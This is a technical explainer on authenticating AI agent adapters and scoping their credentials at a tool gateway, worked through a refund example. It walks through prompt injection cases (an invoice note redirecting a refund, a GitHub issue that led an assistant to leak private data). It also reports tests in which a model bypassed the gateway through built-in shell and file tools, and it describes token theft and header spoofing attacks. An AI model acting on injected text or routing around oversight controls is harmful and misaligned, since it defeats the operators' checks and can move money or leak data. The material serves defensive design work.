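# Authenticated adapter identity and scoped credentials for AI agent tool access

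## What a governed tool call involves, and where identity enters

An AI agent is a language model plus the software that lets it call tools, such as a database query, an email sender or a payment service. Many organisations put a governance layer between their agents and those tools. This service receives each proposed call and decides whether it may proceed. It is called a gateway if the calls themselves pass through it on their way to the tool. An adapter turns an agent's tool call into a request to the governance layer. Authenticated adapter identity means that the layer checks evidence of which adapter sent a request, rather than relying on a name written in the request. Scoped credentials are keys and tokens that prove an identity or a permission, each with a stated limit on what it covers.

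The principles behind this are decades old, but agents have made them harder to apply. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), this is because the party that chooses an action, the user who asked for it, the program that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be different. The number of tools has also grown quickly. The same review cites a count of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol through which AI applications find and call tools on servers. MCP's first design had no authentication, according to South's *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation.

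### One refund, step by step

Suppose a company has an AI accounts assistant that reads invoices and issues refunds of up to 200 dollars. The assistant reaches the company's tools through a gateway it shares with the engineers' coding assistant. A clerk signs in and asks the accounts assistant to refund a duplicate charge of 140 dollars on invoice 4471.

The message goes first to the runtime, the program that runs the model, receives its tool calls and passes them on. Because the clerk has signed in, the runtime has good evidence of who is typing. Little of that evidence is carried into the model's context, where the runtime puts the clerk's sentence alongside the company's instructions, the tool descriptions and the text of the invoice, including a note that the customer attached. The model receives all of this as text and outputs a structured call containing the name of the refund tool,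 the invoice number and the amount.

The runtime hands this call to the adapter, which builds the request for the gateway. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a reference architecture for agents on the container platform Kubernetes, lists the fields of such a request as agent, user, tool, arguments and session attributes. In the refund call, the model supplied only the tool and its arguments. The runtime and the adapter supplied the rest, and the gateway needs some reason to trust those values.

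The adapter also determines what action is being requested. *ZeroGate* (2026) gives the example of a refund, where an adapter must establish the order, amount, currency and destination, whether it works through a browser or a programming interface. Recognising a refund button is not enough. Details can be lost when the adapter translates a request. In tests for *CATP* (2026), an adapter for the coding agent Codex turned two different lists of command arguments into the same string, although running the two lists directly gave different output. This happened before the request reached the policy engine, so the engine could not have distinguished them.

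The gateway now checks the adapter's credential, finds what that identity may request and compares the call with its policy. The refund of 140 dollars is under the limit, so the gateway allows it and sends it to the payment service using a credential that the adapter never held. The gateway could also have refused the call or, as in *AGATE* (2026), held it for a person's approval. Some governance layers don't carry out the call themselves. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes one that returns only a verdict by default, so the runtime must carry out the call and needs some route to the tool.

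The payment service receives a valid company credential, a transaction number and an amount. Unless the gateway forwards more, the service has no record of the clerk, the assistant or the model. It can still apply its own rules, such as rejecting a refund larger than the original charge. *Bounded Agents* (2026) states that a gateway adds to the receiving system's authorization and does not replace it. The result then enters the model's context, where it can influence the next call.

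### Whose identity counts

A principal is any party whose identity counts in a decision. Surapani and colleagues arrange principals in five layers: the human user, the operator (the organisation that configures the agent and provides its credentials), the main agent, any sub-agents it starts, and the tool. The clerk, the company, the accounts assistant and the payment service each fit into one of these layers. The adapter has no layer of its own, which is awkward for anyone building the gateway because the adapter opens the connection.

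Kodathala's design treats the agent's runtime as a separate "service" with its own token, which never stands for a user. The gateway identifies the user from the latest message that carries the user's own cryptographic code, not from what the runtime reports. Keeping these identities separate takes deliberate work because, as Tallam (2026) points out in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, existing policy engines typically reduce a chain of principals to the most recent caller. At the refund gateway, that would drop the clerk's identity and keep only the adapter's.

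None of these identities can come from the model. If a tool call included a field naming the finance director as the person who asked, that field would not prove the director had asked. The model produces the field from its context, and anyone who can place text there can influence it, including the customer who wrote the note on the invoice. The company's own instruction that the model is "the accounts assistant" doesn't prove identity to the gateway either. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, notes that role prompts may steer behaviour but do not by themselves set an enforceable boundary.

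A label that software supplies about itself doesn't prove its identity. Requests under the July 2026 version of MCP carry information about the client, and the sample request in Composio's *The MCP 2026-07-28 Update* gives the name "my-app" and version "1.0". Those two strings are useful for debugging, but any program can send them.

### Two things called an adapter

Published designs use the word "adapter" for software on either side of the governance layer. In *Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026), adapters are on the agent's side, where thin adapters of 200 to 500 lines of code connect nine agent frameworks and protocols to the security system. In *OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), they are on the far side, behind the gateway. They translate a product's own reads and actions into a common tool format, and the agent runtime cannot reach them directly.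 Shajari's architecture has both kinds, called the agent-runtime adapter and the enforcement adapter.

The two components have different identity requirements. The agent-side component runs next to a model that may be acting on hostile text, and another program could try to impersonate it, so the gateway needs proof of the caller's identity. The component near the payment service may hold the payment credential, and its main requirement is to accept calls only from the gateway. It is best to call the agent-side component the "adapter" and the other the "tool-side adapter".

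Adapters on the agent's side also vary in how much they can stop. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) rates interception as strong when governance code runs inside the runtime's own path or before and after each tool call. It rates gateways and adapters that forward session events as moderate, bridges to a third party's managed platform as selective, and observers that receive a receipt after the fact as weak. These ratings are the designers' labels for their own system, not measurements. The weak rating is hard to dispute, though, because an observer that learns of a refund only after it is issued cannot prevent it, even if the observer's identity is authenticated.

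The adapter's job in every position is to translate. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) states, "The adapter does not own policy." A refund limit that exists only in the adapter's code disappears when someone replaces the adapter.

### Evidence and permission

Authentication checks evidence that a caller is the principal it claims to be, and authorization decides what that principal may do. The gateway can authenticate a request from the accounts assistant's adapter and still refuse it because the adapter isn't authorized to issue a 900-dollar refund.

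The simplest credential is a bearer token, a string that works for whoever holds it, as a fixed API key does. This is a problem for agents because, as Surapani and colleagues explain, the receiving service cannot distinguish the intended agent from a compromised runtime with the same key.

Two kinds of cryptographic proof avoid sending the secret. With a message authentication code (MAC), the adapter and the gateway share a secret key. The adapter computes a short code from the key and the message, and the gateway repeats the calculation and compares the results. HMAC, the kind of MAC that Kodathala applies to each user message, builds the code with a hash function, which reduces data of any length to a short fingerprint. With a digital signature, the adapter signs the message with a private key that it shares with nobody, and the gateway checks the signature with the matching public key.

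A MAC and a signature both detect tampering, so the check fails if someone changes a refund from 140 dollars to 190 in transit. They differ in a later dispute, because a gateway that holds the shared key could have produced the MAC itself, but not the signature. Neither prevents an attacker from sending a valid refund message twice, unless the message also contains something that the gateway accepts only once.

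Tokens are usually limited by audience, the one service that should accept the token, and by scope, the set of operations or resources it covers. A token for the accounts assistant could have the gateway as its audience and a scope of reading invoices and issuing refunds. That scope omits the 200-dollar limit, so the gateway has to check the amount separately. Such omissions are typical; Surapani and colleagues observe that ordinary scopes such as "email.send" do not encode the task or the recipient.

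### OAuth's roles in the refund

OAuth is a widely used standard for issuing tokens of this kind, and it divides the software into three roles. The client requests access, the authorization server issues tokens, and the resource server protects the requested resource and accepts or rejects the tokens. OAuth calls the party whose data or authority is at stake the resource owner. In the refund, the adapter is the client, the company's sign-on service can act as the authorization server, and the gateway is the resource server. The Model Context Protocol assigns roles the same way, with the MCP client as the OAuth client and a protected MCP server as the resource server.

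The adapter asks the sign-on service for a token meant for the gateway and attaches it to each request. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires a token on every HTTP request and requires the server to check that it is the token's intended audience. The server returns error 401 for an invalid or expired token and error 403 for a valid token with too little scope, so an operator reading the gateway's logs can often tell a failed identity check from a refused permission.

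When the gateway then calls the payment service, the gateway becomes the client and the payment service guards the resource. The adapter's token does not work there, and MCP forbids a server to pass it along. South says this second hop is not yet fully standardised and often depends on custom code. The white paper also distinguishes authenticating the agent's software from authenticating the user who delegated a task to it, a difference that using one token can obscure. If the adapter obtained its token purely on its own account, the token contains no information about the clerk.

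All of this is optional in MCP. A server that communicates through a local program's standard input and output should take credentials from its environment instead of following the OAuth procedure. A gateway that a vendor says "supports MCP" therefore may not authenticate anybody.

### What can go wrong

Authentication is meant to stop the simplest attack on the refund gateway, in which a caller forges its identity. Another program on the network sends a request labelled as coming from the accounts adapter, and a gateway that checks only the label issues the refund.

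A stolen credential passes that check because the token is real. The security considerations of the Model Context Protocol (2026) mention tokens that clients store and servers cache or log. Zhu and colleagues add that tokens also leak through prompts, code repositories and build systems, and conclude that a gateway needs revocation, rate limits and audit records even for requests that look valid. A compromised runtime is even harder to detect, because it uses the right credential from the right machine. Rajagopalan and Rao assume an attacker may obtain a component's private keys, and rely on policy to limit what those keys can do.

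Permissions can become too broad without an attacker. If the operator gives both assistants one shared credential to save time, the coding assistant can issue refunds. Zhu and colleagues class this as an operator's mistake that silently increases the damage from anything else that goes wrong.

An agent can also be deceived. The note on invoice 4471 might contain an instruction to send the money to a different account. This is prompt injection, text placed so that a model follows it as an instruction, and it works even when every credential in the chain is genuine. Surapani and colleagues treat it as a case of the confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. Kalyanasundaram, in *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents*, describes a demonstration from May 2025 in which a malicious GitHub issue led an assistant to leak data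 from its user's private repositories. Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attack scenarios and found refusal rates from 38% to 100%, with the most expensive model refusing half. Eight scenarios give only a coarse measure, but the rates vary enough that the refund limit should not depend on the model refusing.

Finally, a call may never reach the governance layer. Kodathala tested two runtimes with their built-in shell, file and web tools left on beside the gateway, and the model carried out the sensitive action through the built-in tools. Proof of adapter identity doesn't protect against calls that bypass the gateway. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* restricts agents' outgoing network connections to approved hostnames, which blocks some of these bypasses. The safety proofs in Zhu and Wang's *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) assume complete mediation,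 meaning that every relevant call passes through the checking point, but the operator has to arrange this.

These designs also depend on a trustworthy governance layer. A fully compromised gateway host defeats Kodathala's scheme, and Zhu and colleagues offer no guarantee against a malicious administrator who controls the gateway.

### The decisions that depend on identity

The gateway can make some checks without knowing the caller, such as rejecting a negative amount or a malformed invoice number. But it needs to know the caller to apply the right dollar limit, which is 200 for the accounts assistant and zero for the coding assistant. The list of tools can also depend on identity. In OpenPort, a tool appears to a caller only if the caller holds every scope the tool requires and policy allows the exposure.

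Rate limits are counted per identity, so if the two assistants share one, a runaway test script in engineering can use up the allowance and block the clerk's refunds. Auditing also depends on identity. Kalyanasundaram describes the common shortcut of running an agent inside its user's session, after which the logs can't be used to distinguish the agent's actions from the person's. The operator first notices the problem with a shared identity when revoking access, because cutting off a compromised accounts assistant stops the engineers as well. Separate identities let the company cut off that assistant alone, in a moment.

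It is difficult to measure how much identity adds to a policy on the calls themselves, but Kodathala compares three designs on nine cases from a red-teaming study of live agents. The full gateway, which combines verified users with rules on arguments, blocked all nine. Rules on arguments without verified users blocked four. Delegation tokens without rules on arguments blocked none. Kodathala modelled the two rival designs and decided which cases were in scope, so the exact margins deserve caution. The result for delegation tokens is the most relevant one when a vendor offers authenticated agents but says little about what the gateway then checks.

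## Choosing and registering identities

Before the gateway can check who is calling, the company has to decide what counts as one caller. An identity can belong to the adapter software as a product, to one deployment of it, to a running instance, to a task or to a sub-agent. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) similarly separates the trained model, the configured agent, the running process and the authority a person delegates. The four have different lifetimes, and the survey warns that treating them as one thing leads to mismatched solutions. It also repeats an industry estimate that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys, while only 21.9% treat agents as principals in their own right.

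### Which unit gets the identity

Suppose the company adds a third assistant, for customer support, and all three assistants use the same adapter software. Each assistant runs as 50 instances, so 150 processes connect to the gateway. An attacker takes over one instance of the accounts assistant and copies its credentials. The table shows what the operator must revoke, assuming that each instance has 20 live tasks and that each task has started two sub-agents.

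| Unit with its own identity | Identities at one moment | Identities to revoke | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 1 | 1 | All 150 instances |
| Deployment | 3 | 1 | 50 instances, 49 of them healthy |
| Instance | 150 | 1 | The compromised instance |
| Task | 3,000 | 20 | 20 tasks, until the instance starts more |
| Sub-agent | 6,000 | 40 | 40 sub-agents, until their tasks start more |

A product identity takes the least work to run, and it suits a vendor whose software connects to many other companies' servers. It doesn't work for the refund gateway, which has to tell the assistants apart.

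With deployment identities, the gateway can attach the 200-dollar limit to the accounts assistant, and its log shows which assistant issued each refund, but not which of the 50 processes did. Revoking the identity takes one entry, but the accounts assistant is then down until the operator gives the 49 healthy instances a new key.

Instance identities fix both problems but require issuing 150 credentials to processes that start and stop all day. Software can do most of this work. SPIFFE is a standard for giving running programs an identity, and its reference implementation, SPIRE, checks a process before issuing it a certificate. Otsuka and colleagues list the properties it can check, including the Unix user, the Kubernetes service account and the container image. The operator registers the expected values once instead of enrolling each instance. But if the operator registers a single name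 for all 50 instances, they all receive that name and the log is no more precise than before. The uniqueness of an instance key also depends on how the key is stored. According to the survey, nothing can enforce the uniqueness of a software instance without binding it to hardware.

A task identity connects a refund to the clerk's request about invoice 4471 and expires when the work is done. Revoking task identities achieves little if a compromised instance can request new ones, so each must be tied to an instance identity that can also be revoked. Separate sub-agent identities are worthwhile if the sub-agents have different rights. For example, the accounts assistant might use a sub-agent that can read invoices but not issue refunds, and the gateway could not enforce that limit if the sub-agent had no identity of its own. The gateway must also record each sub-agent's parent, or the sub-agents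 will keep running after the parent is revoked.

These counts assume the attacker obtained only one instance's credentials. If all 50 instances enrol with the same start-up secret, the attacker can use it to enrol a fifty-first, and the operator must replace that secret too.

This gateway could sensibly use three deployment identities for policy, 150 instance credentials for revocation, and a task number in every log entry. Separate task credentials would make sense if the company later starts passing each clerk's authority through the adapter.

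### What a registration record holds

The gateway needs a record of each identity it accepts. Otsuka and colleagues report that the Non-Human Identity Management Group, an industry body, believes every issued identity needs an authoritative registry and an owner of record. For the accounts assistant, the owner could be the finance systems team, which approves changes and responds when the gateway blocks something.

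The record should also contain the adapter's public key, or an address where the authorization server can fetch it. Someone who steals a registry of public keys cannot use them to impersonate an adapter, as they could with shared secrets. The record also sets the permitted audience and the maximum scopes, though a particular token may carry fewer. It needs an expiry date as well, because an identity that nobody renews is probably unmonitored.

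*Agent Identity URI Scheme* (Rodriguez, 2026), a proposal for naming agents, describes a similar record containing the agent's name, its network endpoints, a signed attestation, and registration and expiry times. Each signing key has start and end dates, so an old key and its replacement can overlap. The attestation can list only capabilities within the agent's named area of work, so an agent named for refunds cannot hold an attestation for the whole of finance. Setting an audience for the attestation is optional, and any verifier may accept an attestation without one. Rodriguez recommends setting one for financial approvals, which would include these refunds.

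The company also has to decide which changes create a new identity. In Rodriguez's scheme, an agent keeps its name if it moves to another cloud provider but becomes a new agent if it moves to a different area of work. Otsuka and colleagues describe a stricter design, in which the identity includes a hash of the model's parameters and software version, so any change to the model invalidates it. This gives very good evidence of what was running, but the operator would have to register the agent again after every update. A reasonable compromise is to log the model version and require a new registration when the purpose changes. For example, an accounts assistant that starts handling payroll would need a new registration, because the finance team's earlier approval doesn't cover that work.

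To retire an identity, the operator stops the authorization server from issuing it new tokens and revokes its refresh tokens, the long-lived tokens that a client exchanges for new access tokens. Access tokens already issued may work until they expire, so the gateway should also block the identity. The operator then removes the key but keeps the record, marked as retired. Nobody should reuse the name, because old log entries would then appear to describe the new adapter.

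### MCP's three registration methods

An MCP client needs a client ID before it can request a token from an authorization server. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* lists three options in order of preference. The client uses an ID it already holds for that server, if it has one. Otherwise, it uses a Client ID Metadata Document if the server supports them, or Dynamic Client Registration if not. If none of these works, it asks the user to enter the details.

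Pre-registration is the oldest method. An administrator creates an entry for the adapter at the company's sign-on service, which assigns a client ID and perhaps a secret. The administrator then puts these into the adapter's configuration. The entry proves that somebody with access to the sign-on service accepted this client. Because a client ID is not secret, the adapter still needs a key or a secret to prove that later requests come from it. Carleton and Parecki (2025), in *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents*, consider pre-registration the best choice when the two sides already have a relationship. Pre-registration works poorly for a desktop client whose users connect it to servers created after its release.

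They proposed Client ID Metadata Documents for that case. The client ID is a web address, and the page at that address describes the client. Registration works as follows:

1. The developer publishes a JSON file at an HTTPS address. It contains at least the client ID, a readable name and the permitted redirect addresses. A redirect address is where the authorization server sends the user's browser, with a one-time code, after the user approves.
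2. The client starts a sign-in and gives the file's address as its client ID.
3. The authorization server fetches the file and checks that the client ID inside it matches the address exactly.
4. The server checks that the requested redirect address is in the file and can also check whether its own policy allows the domain.
5. The user sees a consent page and approves. The server sends the code to the redirect address, and the client exchanges it for a token.

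The file proves that whoever controls the web address published those details, including the redirect addresses, but the name and logo are the client's own claims. In *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document*, the draft standard behind the method, Parecki and Smith (2026) warn that a malicious client can copy the name or logo of a well-known one. They recommend that the server display the hostname of the client ID and allow it to show names and logos only for reviewed clients.

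The file alone also does not authenticate the program that sends the address, because the address is public. The file cannot contain a shared secret for the same reason. It can contain a public key, and the client then signs its token requests with the matching private key. MCP leaves this optional, and the sample file in its specification sets client authentication to "none".

In September 2025, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, asked whether to adopt the draft. A reviewer who signed as Neil supported adoption but wrote, "This sounds like a security nightmare." He wanted a signed statement instead of plain JSON, so that a third party could vouch for clients much as certificate authorities vouch for websites. Carleton and Parecki had considered adding signed statements to Dynamic Client Registration but rejected them as more complex. The current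 draft allows a signed statement inside the file but does not require one, so in most cases the domain is still the only evidence.

A metadata file usually identifies a product, since every copy of a desktop client has the same address. The company could publish three files to give its three deployments separate identities. It could also list 50 public keys for the accounts assistant, one per instance, and delete an instance's key if that instance is compromised. The deletion might not take effect at once, because Carleton and Parecki recommend that servers cache these files for up to 24 hours. Changing keys can also disrupt an uncompromised adapter, because the draft lets a server revoke the client's tokens when a key changes.

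The client's owner needs to keep control of the domain for as long as anyone trusts the address. Parecki and Smith point out that anyone who buys the domain after it lapses can take over the client's identity. Deleting the file does not reliably retire the identity. Under the draft, servers are not to discard good cached data after a temporary failure, and it is unclear whether a missing page counts as temporary.

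Dynamic Client Registration, the third method, lets a client register itself. The client sends its name, redirect addresses and other details to the authorization server's registration endpoint. The server stores them and returns a new client ID, sometimes with a secret. Each of the 150 instances could get its own ID this way, but so could an attacker's program, because registration proves only that some program sent a request. If the server returned a secret, later use of that secret shows that the same registrant has come back, but not who it is. The server also accumulates entries without limit and has to decide when to delete them.

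The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol deprecates Dynamic Client Registration but keeps it for servers that don't support metadata documents. Clients that still use it must specify whether they are web applications or native ones, such as desktop programs. If a client omits this, servers that follow OpenID Connect, the sign-in standard built on OAuth, assume it is a web application and may reject a redirect address on the user's machine.

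Since the company runs both the adapters and the sign-on service, pre-registration is the natural choice for the refund gateway. Client IDs can still be web addresses. Parecki and Smith expect businesses to register such addresses in advance, which gives them stable names and published keys without accepting unknown clients. Pre-registration also suits adapters whose files are available only inside the company's network. These adapters cannot rely on automatic fetching because the draft forbids servers to fetch files from private network addresses. Otherwise, an attacker could submit such an address and make the server send requests to an internal service.

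### Impersonation through localhost

Many desktop clients receive the one-time code at localhost, a hostname that points back to the same computer. The client opens a numbered port and waits for the browser to deliver the code there. A metadata file can list a localhost address, but it cannot show which program is listening at that address.

Suppose the coding assistant runs on engineers' laptops and an engineer installs a malicious program. The program starts a sign-in with the coding assistant's real client ID and a localhost redirect address, and listens at that address. The authorization server fetches the real metadata file, so the engineer sees the coding assistant's name and approves. The browser then delivers an authorization code to the malicious program, which exchanges it for a token. PKCE, which MCP requires, does not prevent this. It ensures that only the program that began a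 sign-in can redeem its code, and the malicious program began this one.

Carleton and Parecki's proposal described an attacker taking the same port as the genuine client. According to a later account in Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, the attacker can use any localhost port. That fits the current draft standard, which requires redirect addresses to match exactly, except for port numbers on the local machine.

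Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) specifies three countermeasures. The server must clearly display the hostname of the redirect address, should show an extra warning when a client has only localhost addresses, and may require further attestation. The first two depend on the user and are weak protection, because the genuine coding assistant produces the same hostname and warning, and engineers who see them every week will probably click through.

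Attestation adds evidence about the program itself. Carleton and Parecki suggest that the client's developer run a service that checks the installed application, using Apple's DeviceCheck or Google's Play Integrity, and then signs a short-lived statement for the authorization server. These checks are not available on every platform, and if the service relies on something weaker, such as the client's ordinary login, an attacker could still relay requests to it. They leave full mitigation out of scope and note that Dynamic Client Registration has the same weakness.

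The accounts adapter can avoid the problem because it runs on the company's servers. It can receive codes at an HTTPS address the company controls, or use its private key to obtain a token on its own behalf, without a redirect. The coding assistant on the laptops deserves more suspicion, but its refund limit is zero dollars, so a stolen token can't move money through this gateway.

### Keeping credentials with their issuer

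A client ID that an authorization server assigns identifies the client only at that server. Another server could assign the same string to a different client. Sending the adapter's secret to the wrong authorization server is a bigger concern, because whoever runs that server can use the secret to impersonate the adapter at the right one.

This can happen because an MCP client learns from the MCP server which authorization server to use, and a malicious or compromised MCP server can name one that the attacker controls. MCP therefore requires clients to store credentials from pre-registration or Dynamic Client Registration under the identifier of the authorization server that issued them, and forbids using them with any other authorization server. *MCP's Auth Hardening*, an account of the change by the security vendor Tigera, says that a client could previously present one server's client ID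 to another, and that this sometimes worked. Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that binding credentials to their issuer is long-standing OAuth practice. This binding matters more in MCP because one client may deal with many authorization servers belonging to different organisations.

If the company replaces its sign-on service, it has to register its three deployments again. An adapter with pre-registered credentials should report an error when the authorization server changes, rather than try its old credentials. Client IDs based on metadata documents are an exception because they work at any authorization server that supports them. Each server fetches the same public file, and the client has no shared secret to leak. The new server must still decide whether to trust the domain that hosts the file.

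### Agent names and registries, and who vouches for them

Several projects propose names and directories through which agents from different organisations could find one another. The directory entries contain claims about who operates an agent, what it can do and whether anyone has checked it, and the evidence differs for each claim.

Agent cards offer the least assurance. In A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, an operator publishes a card at a standard web address, listing the agent's name, endpoint, skills and authentication requirements. The operator can sign the card so that readers can detect changes and link it to the publisher's key. Otsuka and colleagues stress that the contents are still self-declared. If a signed card describes a "certified refund agent", the signature proves who published the description, but not that the agent is certified.

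Rodriguez's scheme includes the responsible organisation's domain in the agent's name. The refund agent's name might begin with agent://example.com/finance/refund and end with a unique identifier. The company that controls example.com signs an attestation of what the agent can do, and other parties check it with the company's published key. This makes a named organisation responsible for each claim, although the organisation is vouching for its own agent. Rodriguez's tests, which did not cover whether attestations are true, showed that the naming grammar could describe 369 existing tools and that lookups returned the right entries among 10,000 simulated registrations.

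*Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025) proposes a directory modelled on the internet's domain name system, with certificates, capabilities, security policies and renewal dates for each agent. A certificate can tie a name to a key, but someone else has to verify the listed capabilities. The NANDA Index keeps only a small record for each agent and puts the details in separate documents called AgentFacts. According to *Beyond DNS* (2025), compliance and audit teams vouch for those details in a company's own registry, and accredited bodies do so in an industry registry. Open public registries rely on smart contracts or decentralised protocols for validation and revocation. Such a protocol can check a signature, but the signature means little unless a person or organisation has examined the agent.

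A company's internal directory is closer to what the refund gateway needs. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) describes Microsoft Entra Agent ID, which automatically lists agents built with Copilot Studio or Azure AI Foundry. This helps an administrator find unreported agents, but being listed doesn't show that anyone approved them. The MCP Registry, which *AgentHub* (2025) includes in its comparison, lists MCP servers and their tools, so it covers the services an adapter might call but not the adapter itself.

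None of these outside directories can establish that the accounts assistant may issue refunds at this gateway. The finance systems team has to vouch for that in the company's own registration record.

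## Authenticating the adapter on each request

A registration record lists the adapters that the gateway accepts, but the gateway also needs proof that one of them sent each request. Types of proof differ in what an attacker has to steal to impersonate an adapter, and in whether they still work after a proxy, such as a load balancer, has handled the request.

### The proofs compared

A static API key is a bearer token that stays the same in every request. Anyone who reads one request, or a log that recorded its headers, can use the key until the operator replaces it.

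An adapter can instead sign each request with its private key. It never sends the key, so someone who copies a request can't sign new ones.

Mutual TLS authenticates the adapter when the connection is set up. TLS is the protocol that encrypts web traffic, and normally only the server presents a certificate. With mutual TLS the adapter presents one too, and each side proves during the opening handshake that it holds the private key matching its certificate. SPIFFE, the identity standard for running programs, supplies suitable certificates, each containing a name such as spiffe://example.com/finance/accounts-assistant. Otsuka and colleagues report that the payments company Block uses SPIFFE together with OAuth in production.

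A signed client assertion is used one step earlier, when the adapter requests a token from the sign-on service. Instead of sending a shared client secret, the adapter signs a short statement that contains its client ID, the intended recipient, an expiry time and a unique number. The gateway receives only the resulting token, not the assertion. If that is a bearer token, anyone who copies it can use it without the adapter's key.

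A sender-constrained token closes that gap because it works only when the sender proves that it holds a particular key. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) defines one way to make such a token. The adapter signs a proof when it requests the token, and the sign-on service attaches a fingerprint of the adapter's public key to the token. With each later request, the adapter sends the token and a fresh proof that covers the HTTP method, the address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. The gateway checks that the key in the proof matches the fingerprint.

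The alternative is a certificate-bound token. *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (Campbell, Bradley and colleagues) describes how to tie the token to the certificate that the adapter uses for mutual TLS. The gateway then checks that the certificate on the connection matches the one tied to the token.

| Proof | What the verifier checks | What a thief must steal | After a proxy that ends the TLS connection |
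|---|---|---|---|
| Static API key | The string matches the one on file | The string | Still works, but the proxy can read and reuse it |
| Signed request | Signature over the method, address, body hash, time and nonce | The private key | Still works if the proxy leaves the signed parts alone |
| Mutual TLS with a workload certificate | Certificate chain, expiry, and possession of the key in the handshake | The private key, before the certificate expires | Lost, unless the gateway trusts the proxy to report it |
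| Signed client assertion | The sign-on service checks the signature, recipient, expiry and unique number | The private key, or an assertion not yet used | Never reaches the gateway |
| DPoP token | Token, proof signature, method, address, time, token hash and key fingerprint | The token and the private key | Still works, but the proof doesn't cover the body |
| Certificate-bound token | Token, and its match with the certificate on the connection | The token and the private key | Lost, unless the proxy reports the certificate |

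In every row except the API key's, an attacker who controls the running adapter does not need to commit the theft. Fett and colleagues note that secure hardware stops such an attacker from copying the key but not from using it while the adapter is online.

The adapter's identity comes from the token, which the sign-on service issued after authenticating the adapter in some other way, for example with a signed assertion. A DPoP proof does not identify the adapter by itself, because it contains its own public key and any program can generate a key pair and sign a valid proof.

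Sender-constraining also fails if the gateway does not check that the sender holds the key bound to the token. A server that does not support DPoP would probably accept a DPoP token as an ordinary bearer token. A server that supports both DPoP and bearer tokens must refuse a DPoP token sent without its proof.

For the refund gateway, certificate-bound tokens suit the accounts assistant, which runs on the company's servers and can have workload certificates. DPoP suits the coding assistant on the engineers' laptops. Fett and colleagues had in mind such installed applications, which often have protected storage for keys.

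### What a proxy does to the proof

Suppose the company puts a load balancer in front of the gateway that ends the adapter's TLS connection, reads the request and opens a new connection to the gateway. The adapter's handshake was with the load balancer, so the gateway can verify only the load balancer's identity. Otsuka and colleagues give this as the reason mutual TLS is insufficient for agents, whose calls often cross an orchestrator, a tool gateway and a further service.

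The operator can configure the load balancer to pass the encrypted connection through without decrypting it, so that the adapter and the gateway complete the handshake directly. Alternatively, the load balancer can write the name from the adapter's certificate into a header. The gateway must accept that header only over an authenticated connection from the load balancer, and the load balancer must delete any copy that the caller supplied. If it doesn't, the coding assistant's adapter can write the accounts assistant's name into the header and issue refunds.

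A proof inside the request avoids this dependence on the load balancer. Otsuka and colleagues describe an IETF draft for agents that adds a signed proof token to mutual TLS for this purpose. When they reviewed the draft in April 2026, its security section contained only the words "TODO Security".

A load balancer can make valid signed proofs fail. If it rewrites the address, the check fails unless the gateway compares the signed address with its public name instead of the internal one. If it reformats the body, any signature that covers the body fails. These failures block genuine requests, so operators will notice them quickly and may be tempted to turn the check off.

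### One signed refund request

IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures* is a standard for signing parts of a web request. Each deployment must choose which parts to sign. The selection published by Sigilum, an agent authentication vendor, includes the method, the address, a hash of the body, the agent's key and certificate, a timestamp and a nonce (a value the sender uses only once). The refund request below follows a simpler version of this pattern.

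The clerk has asked for the 140-dollar refund, and the adapter builds this body:

`{"tool":"issue_refund","invoice":"4471","amount":"140.00","currency":"USD"}`

It then signs these fields:

| Signed field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Method | POST | Stops reuse of the signature for another kind of request |
| Address | gateway.example.com/calls | Stops reuse at another service |
| Body hash | SHA-256 of the body | Fixes the tool, invoice and amount |
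| Created | 10:00:00 UTC, 7 October 2026 | Limits how long the request is valid |
| Nonce | A random 128-bit number | Makes the request usable once |
| Key ID | accounts-17 | Tells the gateway which public key to use |

The adapter and the gateway must compute the signature over identical bytes, so they need a canonical encoding, a rule that gives each set of values exactly one written form. Joining the values without separators is unsafe because invoice 4471 with amount 140 and invoice 447 with amount 1140 both give the string 4471140, so one signature would cover both refunds. The standard avoids this for the address and other header fields by putting each on its own labelled line.

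Signatures under the IETF standard don't cover the request body directly, so the adapter hashes the body, puts the hash in a header and signs that header. The body is JSON, which allows extra spaces and any order of fields, so two bodies with the same meaning can have different hashes. The easiest solution is for the adapter to hash the exact bytes it sends and for the gateway to hash the exact bytes it receives, before anything parses them. If a component in between has to rewrite the JSON, both sides must put it into a canonical form before hashing, with sorted fields and one way of writing numbers.

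Two components can parse the same request body differently even when its hash matches. If the body has two "amount" fields, 140 and 900, the policy engine might read 140 while the payment service reads 900. The gateway should therefore reject duplicate fields, parse the body once, and build the payment request from the values it checked.

Let the gateway accept requests for 60 seconds after their creation time, and allow timestamps up to 5 seconds in the future in case the clocks differ. It makes the following checks in order:

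1. The body is below the size limit, there is exactly one signature, and it covers every required field.
2. The key ID belongs to an active registration, and the signature uses the algorithm on record for that key.
3. The creation time is within the window.
4. The method and address match the request received, and the hash of the received body matches the signed hash.
5. The signature verifies with the registered public key.
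6. The nonce is new for this key. The gateway stores it in the same operation, so two simultaneous copies cannot both pass.
7. Policy allows this adapter to make this refund.

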